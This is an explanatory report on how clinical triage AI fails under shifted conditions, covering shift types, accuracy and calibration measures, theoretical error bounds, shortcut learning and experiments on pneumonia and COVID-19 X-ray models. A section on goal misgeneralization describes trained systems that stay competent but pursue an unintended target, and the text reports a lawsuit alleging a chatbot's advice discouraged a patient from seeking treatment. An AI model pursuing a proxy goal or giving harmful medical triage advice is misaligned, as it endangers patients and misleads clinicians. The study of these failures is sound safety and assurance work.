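# Out-of-distribution failure in clinical AI and the assurance that medical triage tools need

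## Medical triage tools and shifts in the conditions of use

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Emergency departments do it because patients often arrive faster than beds and staff become available. In most American emergency departments, a nurse sorts patients using the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from level I for the most critically ill to level V for the least. The nurse relies on a few vital signs, a short conversation and personal judgement. People make similar decisions elsewhere in medicine, such as when a dispatcher ranks emergency calls, a radiologist chooses which scan to open next, or a person at home with chest pain considers whether to call an ambulance.

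A triage tool is software that says how urgently a patient needs care, for use by staff or directly by the public. Developers now train many of these tools on patient records from particular hospitals and years, which reflect particular equipment and habits of care. The tools are then used on other patients. A tool that did well on the first group can do badly on the second, often with no outward sign. This is called out-of-distribution failure. What would a hospital, a company or a regulator have to know before relying on such a tool, and what would they have to keep checking afterwards?

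### Three kinds of triage tool

Hospital risk scores and alarms use a patient's electronic record to estimate the chance of something dangerous, such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or a need for intensive care. Developers build them by collecting records of past visits, pairing what staff had recorded early in each visit with what later happened to the patient, and fitting a formula that estimates the probability of that outcome from the early records. The alarm goes off when a new patient's probability passes a set threshold. However, the outcomes used to fit the formula depend on what the hospital did as well as on how ill the patient was. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) cites models that predict death among intensive-care patients with COVID-19. Those models are highly sensitive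 to each hospital's criteria for admission to intensive care, which vary with demand and capacity.

Image-reading tools reorder a radiologist's worklist. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates them as medical devices, and its *Product Classification* limits this type to triage and notification. The software may move a scan up the list or alert a specialist, but it passes on nothing else from its analysis. Typical targets are a blocked artery in the brain, bleeding inside the skull and a collapsed lung. *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023) models the worklist as a queue, with radiologists as servers and patients' images as customers, and the benefit is the time saved for scans that show disease. These tools usually learn from clinicians' labels. For CuraRad-ICH, a head-scan tool that the FDA (2020) reviewed, experienced radiologists labeled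 the training images. A radiologist still reads every scan, so a miss by the tool delays the diagnosis but need not prevent it.

The tools that the public uses at home have no such second reader. Older symptom checkers lead the user through a fixed series of questions, while general chatbots such as ChatGPT answer whatever the user types. Chatbots are trained first to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and then on human ratings of their answers, which makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Few were designed for triage, but people use them for it. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 American adults, 25% said they use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). A Florida man who had a pulmonary embolism, a clot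 in the arteries of the lung, is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's advice discouraged him from getting treatment and nearly killed him (Tanatarova, 2026, *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*).

All these tools learn the rules they follow, and nobody writes those rules down. A learned rule may differ from the one the tool's makers intended. An alarm meant to detect sepsis might instead respond to a doctor's order for a blood test, which predicts sepsis very well in a hospital where doctors order the test early. As long as the tool stays in that hospital, the two rules give nearly the same answers, so ordinary testing will not tell them apart.

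### Measuring a triage tool

Measures of accuracy compare the tool's answer with a reference standard, a better-informed judgement of how urgent the case was. That judgement may come from experts who review the notes or from what later happened to the patient. In an invented example, 1,000 people come to an emergency department and 20 of them need treatment at once.

| | Needs urgent care | Does not need urgent care | Total |
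|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags as urgent | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Tool does not flag | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 882 of 980, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are true cases, here only 16 of 114, or 14%. Six in seven alarms are therefore false, despite the respectable sensitivity and specificity.

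The four patients in the lower left cell are under-triaged, because the tool rates them as less urgent than the reference standard does. The 98 in the upper right are over-triaged. Published under-triage rates need to be read with their denominator, since the four patients are 0.4% of all arrivals but 20% of the emergencies. The gap is also large in real data on triage by nurses. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.3 million visits to 21 Californian emergency departments and found under-triage in 3.3% of them. Among patients who needed the most critical interventions within an hour of arrival, 60.9% were under-triaged, though most of those were rated only one level too low.

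All the figures in the table depend on the threshold. If the hospital lowers it, the tool will catch more of the 20 but also flag more of the 980. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't measure calibration, which is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a tool is well calibrated, about one in ten of the patients to whom it gives a 10% risk will turn out to have the condition.

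Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, show that a model can discriminate well and still be poorly calibrated. Dividing every probability from a cancer model by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, but the risk estimate for a woman at extremely high risk would then be so low that it counted against advanced surgery. They add that no AUROC value is high enough to label a model useful. Ashour and El-Banna (2026) raise a similar concern in their review of 27 triage studies, where discrimination was often good but calibration reporting and testing at outside hospitals were limited.

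### What can shift

The training distribution is the mix of patients, measurements, practices and outcomes that produced the training data. A case is out of distribution when it arises under conditions that differ from that mix. Statisticians describe these differences using X for all the information the tool receives about a patient and Y for the outcome or correct answer. P(X) is how common each kind of presentation is, P(Y) is how common the condition is, and P(Y|X) is the probability of the condition given a particular presentation.

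In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the probability of each outcome given those inputs, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, a district with many retired people may adopt a triage model trained mostly on data from young adults. An 80-year-old with a given pulse and blood pressure has the same risk in both places, but the training data included few such patients.

In prevalence shift, often called label shift, the proportion of patients who have a condition, P(Y), changes, but the condition looks the same in those who have it, so P(X|Y) is stable. For example, more patients have flu in January than in July, but their symptoms are the usual fever and cough. A patient with a fever is therefore more likely to have flu in January, and the risks that the tool learned go out of date.

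Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of an outcome given a patient's presentation, while the presentations stay the same. It can happen when a new treatment alters the course of a disease or when experts redefine the disease. For example, the Sepsis-3 definition replaced Sepsis-2's signs of inflammation with signs of organ failure. A patient with a fever and a racing pulse could count as a case under the old definition but not under the new one.

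These types of shift are hard to separate cleanly. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, define label shift separately but also list changing prevalence as a cause of concept shift. This is understandable, since a change in prevalence does change P(Y|X). Shifts also tend to occur together. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, judge that such joint shifts are "more common than not in healthcare". One of their examples, close to triage, is a model trained on hospital admissions and then used in general practice. Hospital patients are usually sicker, and a family doctor may already have filtered them, so the move to general practice brings different presentations, fewer serious cases and illness at an earlier stage, all at once.

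Different kinds of shift need different remedies. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators see that the inputs are distributed differently there and apply the standard correction for covariate shift, which gives more weight to the training patients who resemble the new ones. This hardly helps, because the two hospitals use different monitors that produce different numbers for the same patient, so the measurements needed recalibrating. The case is fictional, but the mistake is easy to make because both kinds of shift look much the same in a table of input statistics.

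*dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library for detecting shift. The paper uses the term "silent failures" for systems that keep issuing predictions, with no warning, after their statistical assumptions have stopped holding.

### Why triage is a hard case

True emergencies are rare, so there are few examples for developing or testing a triage tool. In the visits that Sax and colleagues studied, nurses assigned 0.6% to level I. In the invented table above, the 80% sensitivity is based on only 20 patients, and the true value could be anywhere from about 58% to 92% (95% confidence interval). With so few cases, a serious decline in sensitivity at a new hospital could go undetected for months.

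For injured patients, under-triage can worsen the outcome, whereas over-triage mainly burdens the hospital, according to *Effectiveness of a two-tiered trauma team activation system*. The American College of Surgeons accounts for this difference in its targets for trauma care, suggesting acceptable rates of 5% for under-triage and 25% to 35% for over-triage, according to *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care*.

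A risk threshold expresses the same trade-off in numbers. Anyone who acts at a risk of *t* accepts up to (1 − *t*)/*t* false alarms for each true case, or nine at a threshold of 10%. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from different countries, asked about surgery for ovarian tumours, gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, which correspond to 19 and 1.5 false alarms per true case. No data set can settle that disagreement. Over-triage can also cause harm, because every patient whom a tool wrongly moves to the front of a queue delays someone else, who may need care more urgently.

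The third difficulty is that patients who go home may never be seen again. Emergency clinicians in *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department* said they got no feedback on many patients unless those patients came back, and *A Patient Outcomes–Driven Feedback Platform for Emergency Medicine Clinicians* finds that learning from outcomes is particularly hard in this specialty. For a triage tool, this is worse than ordinary missing data because the lost patients are disproportionately those the tool rated as safe. Suppose that three of the four missed emergencies in the table go to another hospital. The first hospital's records will list them as non-urgent, and the tool's measured sensitivity will be 16 of 17, or 94%, when it is really 80%. A model later trained on those records will learn that such patients were fine. A chatbot may have no record of outcomes at all.

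### Assurance and the evidence for it

Given these difficulties, one good accuracy figure is not enough to justify releasing a tool. Assurance is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a tool is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Engineers call the written form a safety case. Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and have since spread to other fields, including healthcare. The people responsible for a safety case maintain it from the start of development until the system is retired.

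Under the definition that Hawkins and colleagues adopt, a safety case must argue that the system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". For a cancer-screening system, they would have the developer specify which types of X-ray machine may supply its images, where in the patient's care it is used and how closely a clinician checks its output. If a hospital changes one of these conditions, the operating environment has shifted and the original argument no longer covers the tool, however strong its evidence was.

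Several kinds of evidence can support such an argument. Theory sets out what a learning system can and cannot guarantee when conditions change. In laboratory experiments, researchers create the shift themselves, so they know exactly what changed, but that shift may never occur in a clinic. External validation tests a model on patients from a place or period that its developers did not use, while internal validation stays within the original population and so reveals little about shift. Field observation follows tools in working clinics, where staff, equipment and patients all change at once. For chatbots, researchers write patient cases and score the urgency of the advice. These cases state the relevant symptoms clearly, which a frightened person at home may not do. Only trials in which people use the tools themselves can measure what they type and what they then decide.

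## What theory says about behaviour under new conditions

Developers usually test a model on a random share of their own records that they held back from training. Call the training distribution P, and call the distribution of patients and outcomes in the place of use Q. A rule *h* turns a patient's data *x* into an answer, and *y* is the correct answer. Expected error is the probability of a mistake in each setting:

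err(h, P) = probability that h(x) ≠ y for a patient drawn from P

err(h, Q) = probability that h(x) ≠ y for a patient drawn from Q

The held-back records estimate the tool's performance in P, the setting they came from, and with enough of them the estimate is very good. The hospital that installs the tool needs to know its performance in Q, the hospital's own setting. Testing on more records from P only makes the estimate for P more precise, so any claim about Q has to rest on some link between the two settings.

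### A bound on error in the new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known result of this kind. Leaving out a correction for finite samples, it reads:

err(h, Q) ≤ err(h, P) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

The error in the new setting is at most the error in the old one, plus half the distance d, which measures how different the two sets of patients look, plus a penalty λ. The distance d is twice the largest gap, across all pairs of available rules, between how often the two rules disagree in P and how often they disagree in Q. The penalty λ is the smallest total error, err(h′, P) + err(h′, Q), that any single available rule h′ achieves.

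To prove the bound, let h* be the best joint rule. On Q, the rule h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on Q at most ½ d more often than on P, and on P they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives err(h, Q) ≤ err(h, P) + ½ d + λ, where λ is the sum of h*'s errors on P and Q.

Developers can estimate err(h, P) from their own labeled records. They can estimate d without labels by training a classifier to guess which of the two hospitals each record came from. If the classifier does no better than chance, d is small. But λ includes an error on Q, which nobody can calculate without the correct answers. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) tabulates two dozen such results, and about two thirds contain a term that developers cannot estimate from the available data.

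Suppose two hospitals have identical patients but use definitions of sepsis that disagree on 10% of them. A tool with 2% error at the first hospital will have between 8% and 12% error at the second, because any rule must be wrong about each disputed patient at one hospital or the other. The distance d is zero, so comparing the two hospitals' input data would not reveal the problem.

The bound is an upper limit on error, and often a loose one, so a high value does not show that a tool will fail. It also counts all mistakes equally. In the previous section's invented emergency department, where 20 of 1,000 arrivals needed urgent care, a tool that flagged nobody would miss all 20 but have an error of only 2%, compared with 10.2% for the tool in the table.

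The problem is worse when the new setting contains patients unlike any in the training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple impossibility argument for this case. Suppose a tenth of the new hospital's patients are children and the training data had none. Two possible worlds could have the same correct answers for every adult but opposite ones for every child. The training data would be the same in both worlds, so the tool would be too, and in one of them it would be wrong about at least half the children, or 5% of all patients. Doctors may have excellent reasons to rule out one of the worlds, but those reasons come from medicine, not from the training data. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) derives a more general lower bound on the error of any learning method, based on how uncertain the new cases' labels remain after the method has used labeled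 old cases and unlabeled new ones.

### Equal test scores, different models

Training may not find a rule that works under both the training conditions and new ones, even when such a rule exists. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-back data. Arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used to start training, then determine which model the developers get.

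Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 days gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2 days, so early case counts fit both pairs equally well. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak under the first pair, and less than 5% under the second.

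The same thing happens in clinical models. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting values in the last stage of training. The models' AUROCs varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the models had similar calibration on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. In a parallel test on skin conditions, accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but for most types chance could explain the extra variation.

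The kidney experiment is closest to triage. The team trained 15 models to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The models differed in random seed and in one component of the network, and their scores on a precision-recall measure ranged only from 34.6 to 36.6. The team then altered the test records by moving every entry to a different time of day and deleting blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. These changes should have little effect on a model that relies on the state of the kidneys, although the test is approximate because kidney function does vary over the day. The scores fell and spread apart, and two models that differed only in seed changed their decisions mostly for different patients. In a preliminary check, a model trained without the time stamps did just as well on the ordinary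 test, so the task had not forced the models to depend on hospital routine.

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, turn this worry into a theorem. They take an input that is zero for every patient in the test data, and two models that are identical except that one gives this input a large weight. Both models make the same test predictions, so their accuracy, calibration and every other statistic of those predictions match. If the input later becomes active, perhaps because a hospital starts filling in a field that used to be blank, their predictions diverge. This proves that such pairs exist, but Shakhovska and colleagues do not claim that deployed models are typically like this. They conclude that certification against such failures requires access to the model's internal workings. That seems too strong for practice,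 since a tester could also fill in the blank field on artificial records and watch the output, although they would first have to think of that field.

### Shortcuts

In the kidney experiment, dropping the questionable signal did not lower the score on the ordinary test. A shortcut is harder to remove when it improves the test score. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected some of the doctors' judgement, which may have been based partly on information missing from the image, so a model had to use them to get the best score.

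*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formally defines shortcut learning by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer beyond what the core part provides, but in use it adds none. A model has learned a shortcut if it relies on the spurious part.

In an invented example, a triage tool takes two yes/no fields as input, "arrived by ambulance" and "urgent symptoms". In the training data, the ambulance field matches the patient's true urgency in 95% of cases and the symptoms field in 85%. Then the ambulance service changes its policy and takes more minor cases, while more seriously ill people come by car. The ambulance field now matches in only 60% of cases, but the symptoms field still matches in 85%.

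| Rule | Correct before the change | Correct after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the ambulance field | 95% | 60% |
| Follow the symptoms field | 85% | 85% |
| Best combination learned before the change | 95% | 60% |

A developer who picks the rule with the better test score will choose the ambulance rule, which scores ten points higher now but will soon score 25 points lower. Giving the model both fields doesn't help if half the patients are urgent and each field errs independently and equally often in both directions. The best learned combination then follows the more reliable field whenever the two disagree, so it makes the same decisions as the ambulance rule alone.

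The risk estimates are also wrong after the policy change. For a patient who walks in with urgent symptoms, the model learned a 23% chance of true urgency, but the real figure is now 79%. Of the 500 urgent patients in every 1,000, the model used to miss 25 and now misses 200, of whom 170 have urgent symptoms on record. At 60%, the ambulance field is still slightly informative, so it does not quite meet the formal definition above. Real clinical shortcuts probably also tend to weaken rather than vanish.

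Training can strengthen a network's preference for a shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, studied a small two-layer network whose correct answer depends on whether two yes/no features differ, so neither feature is useful alone. A third feature matches the answer in nearly all training examples. They proved that the network learns this third feature first, and exponentially fast. Once the network classifies most examples confidently, learning slows and the real pattern stays suppressed. Accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut works and 0% where it fails, even with enough data to learn the real pattern had there been no shortcut.

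The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink toward zero as the number of features grows, so it does not cover a steady 5% of exceptions, as in the ambulance example. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the real pattern but also keeps the shortcut.

### When only prevalence changes

A tool can be less reliable in a new place even if it uses no shortcut and recognizes the disease as well as before. If a tool with sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 moves from a clinic where 10% of patients have the condition to one where 1% do, and both figures stay the same, the share of its positive results that are correct falls from 50% to about 8%.

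| Per 1,000 patients | 10% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| True cases flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Non-cases flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 8.3% |
| True cases not flagged | 10 | 1 |
| True cases among unflagged patients | 1.2% | 0.1% |

The error rate is 10% in both columns, so a hospital that tracked only overall accuracy would see no change, though its nurses would notice that eleven of every twelve alarms are now false. The reverse change is more dangerous. If a tool moves from the second clinic to the first, or an epidemic arrives, its alarms are more often correct, but an unflagged patient is about eleven times as likely to be a true case as before.

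Under pure prevalence shift, a predicted risk can be corrected exactly by converting it to odds, multiplying by the odds of the condition in the new setting, and dividing by the odds in the old one. A fall in prevalence from 10% to 1% divides the odds by 11. A predicted risk of 50% (odds of 1 to 1) therefore becomes odds of 1 to 11, or 8.3%, as in the table.

Clinical data often break the assumption that P(X|Y) is stable. In the general practice example from Butler and colleagues, true cases are rarer and their signs are fainter. Correcting for the lower prevalence would reduce every patient's estimated risk when true cases are already harder to detect.

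A correct average also does not protect the patients who matter most in triage, those who have the outcome (the true cases). *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines conformal prediction, a method that gives each patient a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set contains the right one for, say, 90% of patients. The guarantee covers all patients together. If a share α of sets may be wrong and the prevalence is π, the guaranteed coverage among true cases is only 1 − α/π. In the paper's lung cancer cohort, where 22.8% of patients had the outcome, a 90% overall guarantee meant guaranteed coverage of only 56% for true cases. At a prevalence of 10% or less, true cases have no guaranteed coverage. Correcting for prevalence reduced the number of patients sent for human review in that cohort, partly by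 clearing some who later had the outcome.

### Loss of skill and goal misgeneralization

AI safety researchers distinguish two ways a trained system can fail under new conditions. It may lose its skill and behave more or less incoherently, or it may stay skilful but pursue the wrong goal, which they call goal misgeneralization.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a video game called CoinRun. They trained an agent by rewarding it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

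Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the definition to any learning system. The system must have received correct feedback during training and, in the new setting, must still be capable of the intended task but behave in a way that fits a different task. It does not need an internal representation of a goal. In one of their examples, a language model received ten worked examples of arithmetic in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering.

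Some clinical failures look like loss of skill. If a hospital buys monitors that report the same pulse or pressure on a different scale, a model's output may become close to noise. The sepsis alarm that responds to a doctor's order for a blood test is nearer to goal misgeneralization. It predicts the doctor's suspicion, and may still do so very well at a hospital where doctors order the test late. There it would sound after someone had already thought of sepsis and stay silent for patients nobody had suspected. People easily confuse this with the case of a model that learns to predict admission to intensive care. If developers wanted to predict severity but trained the model on admissions, the feedback itself was wrong, and Shah and colleagues treat that as a faulty specification rather than goal misgeneralization.

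The analogy is weak in places. Langosco and colleagues concede that skill and goal are hard to separate in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, as most hospital risk scores do. The ambulance model's results fit either description, that it has lost much of its ability to detect urgency or that it still tracks ambulance arrivals as well as ever. Shah and colleagues tentatively suggest testing whether a little extra training quickly restores the intended behaviour. A model that had learned to read symptoms but gave them too little weight would pass, while one that had never learned to read them would fail.

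The danger also depends on the type of system. An agent can use its skills to reach ever worse situations, whereas a risk score is one number that staff may ignore. A chatbot falls between the two, because over several turns it can influence what a patient reports and decides.

The distinction still affects which remedy to choose. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that measures that normally improve performance in new settings can backfire if the target is wrong, because the system then pursues that target more competently. For example, a sepsis model trained on more data from the same hospital might become better at predicting blood-test orders rather than sepsis.

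*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes changing what training optimizes. Ordinary training maximizes average performance, so rare situations in which the right and wrong targets differ have little effect on it. The proposed method instead minimizes regret, the gap between the best achievable result and the actual one, in whichever situation that gap is largest. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximizes the average, but not under the proposed method. In simple grid-world games, existing regret-based methods were more robust, though they did not always find the ideal solution. A hospital would still need training cases in which the two targets differ, such as septic patients for whom nobody ordered the test.

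### What the available guarantees assume

The standard correction for covariate shift weights each training patient by q(x)/p(x), which is how much more common such patients are in the new setting than in the old. The weighted average error on the training patients then equals the expected error on patients in the new setting.

This assumes that patients with the same recorded data have the same risk in both places, and that every kind of patient in Q also occurs in P. The first assumption is doubtful for clinical records because they omit much of what determines risk, including how ill a patient looks and why a family doctor referred them. It also fails when the two places use different measuring equipment, as with the two monitors that Butler and colleagues imagined.

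Reweighting makes estimates less precise even when both assumptions hold. If people over 80 make up 2% of 1,000 training records and 20% of the new patients, each of the 20 older patients in the training data gets a weight of 10. The estimates are then about as precise as estimates from 377 unweighted records. Redko and colleagues also list five papers that prove impossibility results for learning without labels from the new setting. All five assume covariate shift, so that assumption alone is not enough to make such learning possible.

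Causal invariance, a more ambitious approach, uses data from several hospitals and keeps only the relations between inputs and outcome that hold in all of them, in the hope that these reflect causes and will hold elsewhere. This would work against the ambulance shortcut only if the training hospitals had different ambulance policies, because under a shared policy the shortcut would look as stable as any symptom.

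Medicine adds a further difficulty because symptoms are mostly effects of disease rather than causes. Flu causes fever, for example, and because flu is seasonal, the probability that a patient with a fever has flu changes over the year. A method that looks for a constant P(Y|X) could therefore discard fever as a predictor.

In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) point to theoretical work showing that in some settings such methods cannot fundamentally improve on pooling all the data and training as usual, and to experiments in which careful pooling was highly competitive. They ask what guarantees data from well-equipped hospitals can support for rural patients whom no developer has studied. They show that without assumptions linking the populations, an absolute guarantee can be impossible however many hospitals contribute data, because the hospitals might all resemble one another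 and differ from the rural clinic.

Training on data from several hospitals gives only a relative guarantee. Each hospital's data eliminate the rules that perform badly there, and the learned model will then do at least about as well in a new place as the worst remaining rule. This guarantee is useful only if the hospitals were varied enough that every remaining rule is good. Requiring rules to perform well at every hospital takes an amount of labeled data that grows in proportion to the number of hospitals. Dwork and colleagues found that this growth disappears if a remaining rule may fail at a small fraction of hospitals, such as 1%.

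Another of their results is less encouraging for a small hospital that hopes to adapt a model with a few of its own cases. In the worst case, a small labeled sample from the new setting does not reduce how much other data is needed until the sample is large enough to train a model by itself. But testing a finished model takes far less data than training one. About 400 labeled local patients are enough to estimate its overall error to within five percentage points. Estimating sensitivity to the same precision takes longer. If the true value is around 80%, it requires some 250 emergencies, which at 2% prevalence means waiting for about 12,000 patients.

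## Laboratory experiments with constructed shifts

Laboratory experiments can separate causes of failure that change together in a working hospital. Researchers choose two sets of records, or alter one of them, and hold everything else fixed. Most of these experiments use medical images, partly because privacy law makes it harder to share patient records.

### Pneumonia and the hospital behind the image

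In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one neural network on NIH images, another on Mount Sinai images and a third on both, then tested all three on images not used in training.

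The AUROC of the model trained on NIH images fell from 0.750 on NIH images to 0.695 on Mount Sinai images, and that of the model trained on Mount Sinai images fell from 0.802 at Mount Sinai to 0.717 on NIH images. Neither model's AUROC fell clearly on the Indiana images, but that set had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a decline. A model trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on the Indiana images.

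The same model that scored 0.931 on the pooled test set scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The pooled score was higher because pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images. The AUROC is the share of case and non-case pairs in which the case is ranked higher, with ties counted as half. In the pooled test set, about 73% of these pairs match a case from Mount Sinai with a non-case from the NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gets all of those pairs right without using the images. It gets about 2% of pairs wrong and ties on the rest, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested this rule and obtained 0.861.

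A network can exploit this only if the hospital can be identified from the image. To test whether it could, the team trained a network to identify the source, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But covering the token would not have solved the problem, because when the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, most regions alone were enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

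The pneumonia model could therefore have used the hospital as a shortcut. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues assembled five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / at NIH | AUROC on new images from both hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
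| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model did on the ordinary test, but it did no better in Indiana. With equal prevalence, the model scored nearly the same on both tests. The rise in the middle column is solid evidence of a shortcut. The apparent fall in the right-hand column is weaker evidence because, with 39 cases, the confidence intervals overlap. The balanced model's score of 0.732 in Indiana shows that the networks had learned something about pneumonia itself.

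Pooling hospitals distorted the test score that a developer would have reported, but it did not obviously make the model worse elsewhere. Of the three models trained on the full data, the pooled one scored highest in Indiana, although the intervals again overlap.

The problem can also arise within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays in a test set was taken on a ward or in the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and 41.1% of the ward images showed pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of the emergency ones. The researchers noticed the scanner difference only afterwards, when they looked through the images by hand.

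### COVID-19 and the source of the data

Two years later, many groups published models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Images of the new disease were scarce, so developers commonly took positive images from one collection and negative images from another. Any difference between the collections then matched the diagnosis perfectly.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt this setup. Their first data set combined 408 positive images, gathered largely from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 negative images from the NIH. In the second, both kinds came from the Valencia region of Spain, but the positives came from more hospitals than the negatives and from a different period. Models trained on the first set had an AUROC of 0.992 on new images from that set and 0.76 on the Spanish images.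 Guessing scores 0.5, so the models lost about half of their advantage over guessing. When the team reversed the test, models trained on the Spanish set fell from 0.995 to 0.70.

A drop like this can have causes other than a shortcut, so the team tested other explanations. One was that the networks were too complex, but simpler networks had the same gap. Another was that the task itself had changed. Images in scientific papers probably show obvious disease, whereas the Spanish images were labelled positive from laboratory tests and might show no signs of it. The team therefore counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

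The team next examined which parts of the images the networks relied on. Saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its influence on the output, highlighted the lungs in some images, but also the left-right markers, the image edges and the diaphragm. The team also trained a second kind of network to redraw positive images as negative ones and vice versa. This network altered the cloudiness of the lungs, a plausible sign of disease, but frequently changed the markers and borders too.

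Saliency maps are only suggestive, so the researchers tested the model by editing the images. They swapped the left-right markers of one positive and one negative X-ray. The model's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative patient rose from about one in a million to about 50%, though nothing in the lungs had changed. When they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size instead, only four had a larger effect. The positive patient's estimate fell after the marker swap but stayed above 98%, so the marker was one of several clues the model used. Moving the shoulders higher in negative patients' X-rays, where they tended to be in the positive collection, also raised the estimate. In the reported example, this multiplied the odds of COVID-19 by about 700. Similar edits to a random sample of images confirmed that the effect was general.

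To remove a known shortcut, the team cropped away the outer part of every image, which contained most of the markers, and retrained the models. Performance on the other data set did not improve, presumably because many other clues to the source remained. The team got better results by building a third data set, whose positive and negative images came from the same Spanish hospitals over the same period. Although it had about a twentieth as many images as the second set, models trained on it scored 0.80 on the first data set, compared with 0.70 for models trained on the second.

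DeGrave and colleagues judge that only a minority of the original models' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19, though they could not measure the share directly. Half of the performance was lost on new data, and some of the rest may have come from shortcuts that work in both data sets. For example, men were more often positive in both, and the same kind of network could recognize a patient's sex from X-rays in either. A test at another hospital would not expose a shortcut like that. Zech and colleagues give an example closer to emergency care. Many X-rays labeled as showing a collapsed lung also show the chest tube that doctors inserted to treat it. A model that detects the tube could do well at every hospital and still miss a newly arrived patient who has no tube yet.

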